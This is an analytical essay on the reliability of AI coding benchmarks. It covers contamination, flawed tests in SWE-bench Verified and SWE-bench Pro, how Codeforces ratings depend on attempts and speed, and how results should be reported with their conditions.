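Entering a model in a live contest removes most doubt about whether the problems are newer than its training data. At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. By comparison, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reports medal-level scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini on past ICPC and IOI problems, whose solutions may have been online for years.

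The sample is small, though. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on such problems, and the finals are held only once a year. ICPC teams may also resubmit after a wrong answer, with a time penalty, so 12 out of 12 is not a first-attempt score. The score also doesn't show how many programs the system wrote before it chose one to submit, or what they cost. It is still strong evidence of skill, because a system can't recall a memorised solution to an unpublished problem, however many attempts it makes. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had solved no new medium or hard Codeforces problems in a single attempt.

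### Private and rewritten problems

Private problems can stay useful as a test for longer than public ones. OpenAI recommends using them but describes this as resource-intensive, because experts have to write the tasks and trained reviewers may have to grade the answers. Secrecy is also imperfect, because testing a model through its developer's servers means sending the developer the problems.

The larger drawback is that outsiders can't check the result. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published nothing about what the tasks were or how it vetted them, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail listing the reviewers' findings, any requirements that the tests assume but the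 task doesn't state, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A company could publish most of this without revealing the tasks.

Rewriting old problems takes less work, but the change has to make the old program wrong. If only the story around the task changes, a model that recognises the task can still use the program it memorised. If a tester changes HumanEval's sum of the odd numbers in even positions to a sum of the even numbers in odd positions, a model that repeats the old solution will fail. These two versions also seem about equally hard. For longer problems, the tester would need people to solve both versions to check this, as Zhang and colleagues arranged for school arithmetic.

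Comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems within an old test takes even less effort. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the HumanEval and MBPP problems most and least similar to training data. But the most familiar problems are probably also among the easiest, so memorisation may account for only part of those gaps.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

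In February 2026, eighteen months after introducing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and contamination.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail of the original fix. For example, the tests for a task on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour the description didn't cover. A task from SymPy describes one bug, but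 its tests check the fixes for three.

A model that solved every other task but none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. The audit probably understates the number of flawed tasks. It covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was unlikely to find many tests that were too lenient, and Aleithan and colleagues reported lenient tests as one of the main faults in the original SWE-bench.

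The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from Django, requires a parameter called edit_only, which isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added the parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django's later history might have made the same guess. That knowledge is useful, but it wouldn't help with a project that wasn't in the model's training data.

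OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix and tried to draw out details of it. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task given only the task's identifier.

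This is much more direct evidence than a fall in scores at a cutoff, because the models reproduced memorised text. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce, or estimate how many points this added to the model's score. OpenAI's conclusion that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published figures don't measure that effect.

### SWE-bench Pro

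OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are meant to be longer and more realistic. When OpenAI questioned models about them, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

A critical post published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested change. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests required a wrong answer because the project's own code treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The auditor quotes Claude's analysis for several of the tasks, so the individual judgements need checking, but these two examples are clear.

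OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

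The score of 80.3% means that the model solved about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the tasks it solved were broken. If 249 were broken, the minimum is 105. Lenient tests could explain some of these successes, as they were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The rest, at least 26 to 36, must have come from lucky guesses at unstated requirements, memorised fixes, or tasks that the reviewers had wrongly called broken. Outsiders can't tell which because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

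Models can also look up an answer during a test. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that hides the project's history, which a model could search for the fix, and blocks access to GitHub. New problems alone don't stop a model from looking up a fix that is already online when the test takes place.

### Ten submissions and a Codeforces rating

OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2,727 for o3. The only rule raoxj could find for that rating was in an earlier description of OpenAI's reasoning models, where OpenAI wrote that the evaluations "closely matched competition rules and allowed for 10 submissions".

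A contestant with that rating might be expected to solve problems rated about 2,700 half of the time, but in raoxj's analysis, o3 could have earned it by solving easier problems quickly. Codeforces awards fewer points for a problem as a contest goes on, and people often solve the hardest problem they can manage in the second half, when it is worth less than 60% of its full points. A model that answers within a minute gets nearly all the points. In three recent Division 1 contests, such a model could have earned a performance rating of about 2,727 by reliably solving problems rated 1,600 to 1,700 and having a 69% to 83% chance of solving one rated 2,100 to 2,400.

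Failed submissions would have changed this only slightly. If the model made one wrong submission on every problem, losing 50 points each time, it would need a 79% to 93% chance on the same problem. This is still a very strong result, but the rating measures speed as well as the difficulty of the problems a model can solve. *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates that assuming instant typing adds 200 to 300 points to the rating.

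Quan and colleagues state their rules more fully in *CodeElo*. They submitted programs to Codeforces itself, so the site's own tests decided the result. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem, and failed attempts lowered its score, as they do for people. The researchers assumed that every program arrived in the first minute, so the models' ratings include an advantage for speed. OpenAI's o1-mini reached a rating of 1,578, higher than nearly 90% of human contestants.

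GPT-4o has a rating from each of three methods: 808 from OpenAI with ten submissions, 668 in CodeElo with up to eight, and 592 in LiveCodeBench Pro with one. The order matches the number of attempts, but the problems, calculations and versions of the model also differ. A test of o4-mini isolates the effect better:

| Model and conditions | Rating |
|---|---|
| o4-mini-medium, one attempt, no tools | 1,793 |
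| o4-mini-medium, ten attempts, no tools | 2,334 |
| o4-mini-high, one attempt, no tools | 2,116 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figure, several attempts and a terminal | 2,719 |

"Medium" and "high" are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. Nine extra attempts raised the medium version's rating by 541 points, equivalent to multiplying the odds of solving a given problem by about 22. No version solved any hard problem, even with extra attempts.

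Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points to the terminal, where a model can run its code and compare it with a slow but reliable solution. But the gap may also reflect the reasoning setting, since with one attempt the high version rated 323 points above the medium version. If OpenAI used the high setting, the terminal might account for much less than 400 points. The researchers couldn't make the direct comparison because they gave the high version no more than three attempts, partly because each pass cost about $200.

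The number of submissions also excludes any programs the model wrote and discarded. Some announcements omit even the number of submissions. Google's claim that Gemini 3 Deep Think has a Codeforces rating of 3,455, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, is a single line without the number of attempts allowed.

### When one attempt includes many revisions

A label such as "pass@1" or "single attempt" does not make the number of attempts plain when the model can run and revise its code. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models 55 puzzles from a game about programming tiny processors. Each model had one scored attempt per puzzle, which Wincon labels pass@1, but it could keep improving its program for 10 to 45 minutes.

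This test guards against memorisation in an unusual way, by checking whether models can beat published records. The game scores a program by its speed and size, and players have published their best results for a decade. The models found 133 combinations of scores that improved on the players' best trade-offs, including three outright speed records. They may have started from techniques in their training data, but they can't have achieved these improvements just by copying the published records.

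Scores also depend on the software around the model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks. In Google DeepMind's comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% with the standard software and 62.2% with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex.

The difference is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test outside coding. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's verified results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra is therefore behind when both models use the standard setup. It is ahead if each company may adapt the setup, but that could change once someone does so for Fable. The standard score is better for comparing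 models, though the adapted score is more useful to someone who will use that setup.

The research organisation METR tests models on longer tasks that involve running and revising code. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. Recall of old contest solutions can't explain results like these. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model can be trusted with one.

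### A result with its conditions stated

The o4-mini-high result from LiveCodeBench Pro is one of the better documented ones. A full report of it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | o4-mini-high, version of 16 April 2025 |
| Training cutoff | 31 May 2024 |
| Problem dates | Up to 25 April 2025; earliest date not given |
| Problems | 71 easy and 71 medium, inferred from the percentages; number of hard problems not given |
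| Attempts | One program per problem |
| Feedback | None; no terminal and no test results |
| Selection | None; the only program counts |
| Scoring | Solved only if the program passes every hidden test |
| Cost | About $0.10 and 23,819 tokens per problem |
| Result | 83.1% of easy, 53.5% of medium and 0% of hard problems |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 73% to 90% for easy and 42% to 65% for medium |

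The scoring entry matters because studies can score the same problems differently. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses 332 problems from LiveCodeBench Pro but reports the share of tests passed, so a program that fails one test in ten would get 90% in that study but zero under the all-or-nothing scoring used here.

The missing start date is the most serious gap, because o4-mini-high may have trained on any problems older than June 2024. The cost is also uncertain, because $200 for a pass through all 584 problems would be $0.34 per problem, more than three times the figure in the table. The selection entry for o4-mini-medium's ten-attempt result would have to show that the hidden tests were used to pick the correct program.
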